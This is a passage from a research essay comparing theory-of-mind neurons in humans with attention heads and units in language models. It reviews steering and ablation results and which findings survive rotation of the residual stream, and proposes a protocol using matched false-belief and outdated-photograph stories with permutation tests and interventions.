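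Subtracting the difference from false-belief prompts had less effect. It also redirected attention, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%, about as much as with the control directions. The team chose the strength of four by looking at results on the test prompts, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The code problems also test whether the heads track the position of the answer. The stories can't test this, because in them an outdated belief always points to the first place mentioned and an up-to-date one to the second. In the code problems, the heads' outputs grouped programs by whether the list was a copy (a correlation of 0.85) much more than by which item was being asked about (0.14) or its position in the text (0.21). When the right answer was in the same position in both programs, swapping the heads' outputs still had about 90% to 99% of its usual effect.

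### What this means for belief cells

In the human study, the belief cells' response did not carry over to outdated photographs, but Sahin and colleagues found that the signal that determines belief answers in Qwen also works for photographs and even for code. If the responsive dimensions in the 2023 model study carry this signal, their resemblance to the human cells is misleading. Nobody knows whether they do, because Jamali and colleagues ran no photograph control on them.

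The result may not hold for Falcon-40B, an older and weaker model that might not have such heads. Sahin and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed circuits specific to beliefs. They used three story templates in two models, and a correlation of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs does not rule out differences between the two.

The finding may also explain why ablating theory-of-mind units often did no special harm. If a model uses the same mechanism for false beliefs and outdated photographs, a localizer that contrasts the two subtracts out that mechanism and selects the units that matter least for detecting a false belief. Jamaa and colleagues suggested two other explanations. Photograph questions could test this one, because if it is right, ablating the heads that Sahin and colleagues found should harm answers about both beliefs and photographs.

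### Which results depend on the axes

Rotating the residual stream leaves the attention heads' outputs unchanged, so it does not affect results about heads or about directions within their outputs. A subspace of the stream rotates with the stream. If the matrix P projects onto a subspace and Q is the rotation, then QPQᵀ projects onto the same subspace in the rotated model, and replacing the activations in that subspace has the same effect on the answers.

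Individual weights depend on the choice of axes. Each weight in an attention head's reading matrix links one dimension of the stream to one number inside the head, and rotating the stream's axes mixes that weight with the others in its row. After a rotation, the sensitivity that Wu and colleagues found would no longer be confined to a few weights. But a rotation preserves the sum of the squared gradients along each row, and the rows correspond to the frequencies of the position embedding. Their finding that sensitivity is concentrated at certain frequencies might therefore hold in any basis.

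| Study | Unit | Survives a rotation of the stream? | Separate data for selection and testing? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Direction in a head's output | Yes | Yes for the directions; a search set the number of heads and the strength | Adding the direction |
| Prakash and colleagues | Subspace of the stream, or the whole vector | Yes | Yes, 80 examples to find each subspace and 80 to check it | Copying between stories |
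| Wu and colleagues | Single weight | No | Partly: separate stories, but the reported number of weights is the one that did most harm in the test | Overwriting the weights |
| Sahin and colleagues | Attention head, and directions in heads and the stream | Yes | Partly: separate halves for the stream, the same prompts for steering heads within a domain | Replacing and steering outputs |

Attention heads are the best candidates for physical units of the model, since each has its own weights and attention pattern. But a head outputs a vector, while a cell has a single firing rate, so comparing the two also requires choosing a direction in the head's output.

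### A protocol for comparing cells with model units

A sound comparison would start with new stories. Brain-imaging researchers have long paired false beliefs with outdated photographs. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* gives an example in which Julia sees an ice cream van go to the lake and misses its turn towards the town hall. In the matching photograph story, the van moves from a pond to a market place. A language model might respond to such differences in wording, so each scenario should use the same places throughout:

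| | Out of date | Up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Julia sees the van at the lake and leaves. It moves to the town hall. | The van moves from the town hall to the lake while Julia watches. |
| Photograph | Julia photographs the van at the lake. It moves to the town hall. | The van moves from the town hall to the lake, and then Julia photographs it. |

The right answer is "the lake" in all four versions. In half of the scenarios, the van should stay at the lake in the up-to-date versions, so that the answer is not always the second place mentioned. Ten stories of each kind may have been too few for earlier localizers, so the experiment could use 80 scenarios, or 320 trials. This is probably too many for one operation, but patients with electrodes implanted for several days could hear them over several sessions. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026)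 also provides new theory-of-mind localizer data for language models, which could be a source of more material.

1. Record one value per unit on each trial, during the question. For a cell this is the firing rate. For a model it is the average activation of a dimension, MLP neuron or sparse feature, or of a head along a fixed direction. If there are 200 cells, draw 200 model units at random, many times, since the best of 8,192 units will usually beat the best of 200.
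2. Choose units using 40 scenarios. For each unit, subtract the up-to-date value from the out-of-date value in every belief pair, and divide the average difference by its standard deviation. Keep the 20 units with the largest results in either direction, and note the direction of each. Choose the model's layer, and any direction within a head, on these scenarios too.
3. Test the 20 units on the other 40 scenarios. Divide each unit's difference by its standard deviation from step 2, reverse the sign for units that respond negatively, and add up the results. A pair counts as correct if the sum is positive. Count the correct belief pairs, then the correct photograph pairs, without choosing new units.
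4. Calculate significance by swapping the labels within pairs at random. For a fixed set of units, each swap turns a correct pair into an incorrect one or the reverse, so this amounts to tossing 40 coins. To test whether beliefs and photographs differ, swap each scenario's belief result with its photograph result at random.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the model after 100 random rotations of the stream, if the units are dimensions, and for copies of the model with random weights.
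6. Repeat everything with units chosen on photographs and tested on beliefs.

Suppose the cells get 30 of the 40 belief pairs right and 21 of the 40 photograph pairs, while the model's dimensions get 36 belief pairs and 34 photograph pairs. Guessing would get 30 or more of 40 pairs right with a probability of about 0.001, so the cells distinguish the beliefs. The model's higher score means little because its activations have no trial-to-trial noise. The photograph results matter more because only the model's response carries over to photographs, which suggests that its units are probably detecting a mismatch of any kind.

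The comparison models could change this conclusion. If rotated dimensions also average about 36 belief pairs, the native axes have no advantage. If copies of the model with random weights get 33 pairs, the wording of the stories explains most of the result.

The last step is to intervene in the model, again on the 40 test scenarios. In the false-belief story, the experimenter replaces the chosen units' values with those from a version in which Julia watches the van leave for the town hall. If the units matter, the model's answer should move from the lake to the town hall, and it should move more than when the experimenter replaces the values of random units with similar averages and variances. The answer to where the van really is should stay the same. Doing the equivalent with the photograph stories would show whether the units affect only beliefs.

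Researchers cannot make the same replacement in a patient's cells. The closest equivalent is the human study's comparison between trials that people answered correctly and trials they answered incorrectly. Researchers can make this comparison in the model too, provided they sort the trials by the model's own answers rather than by the answers of a classifier trained on its activations, as was done in 2023.
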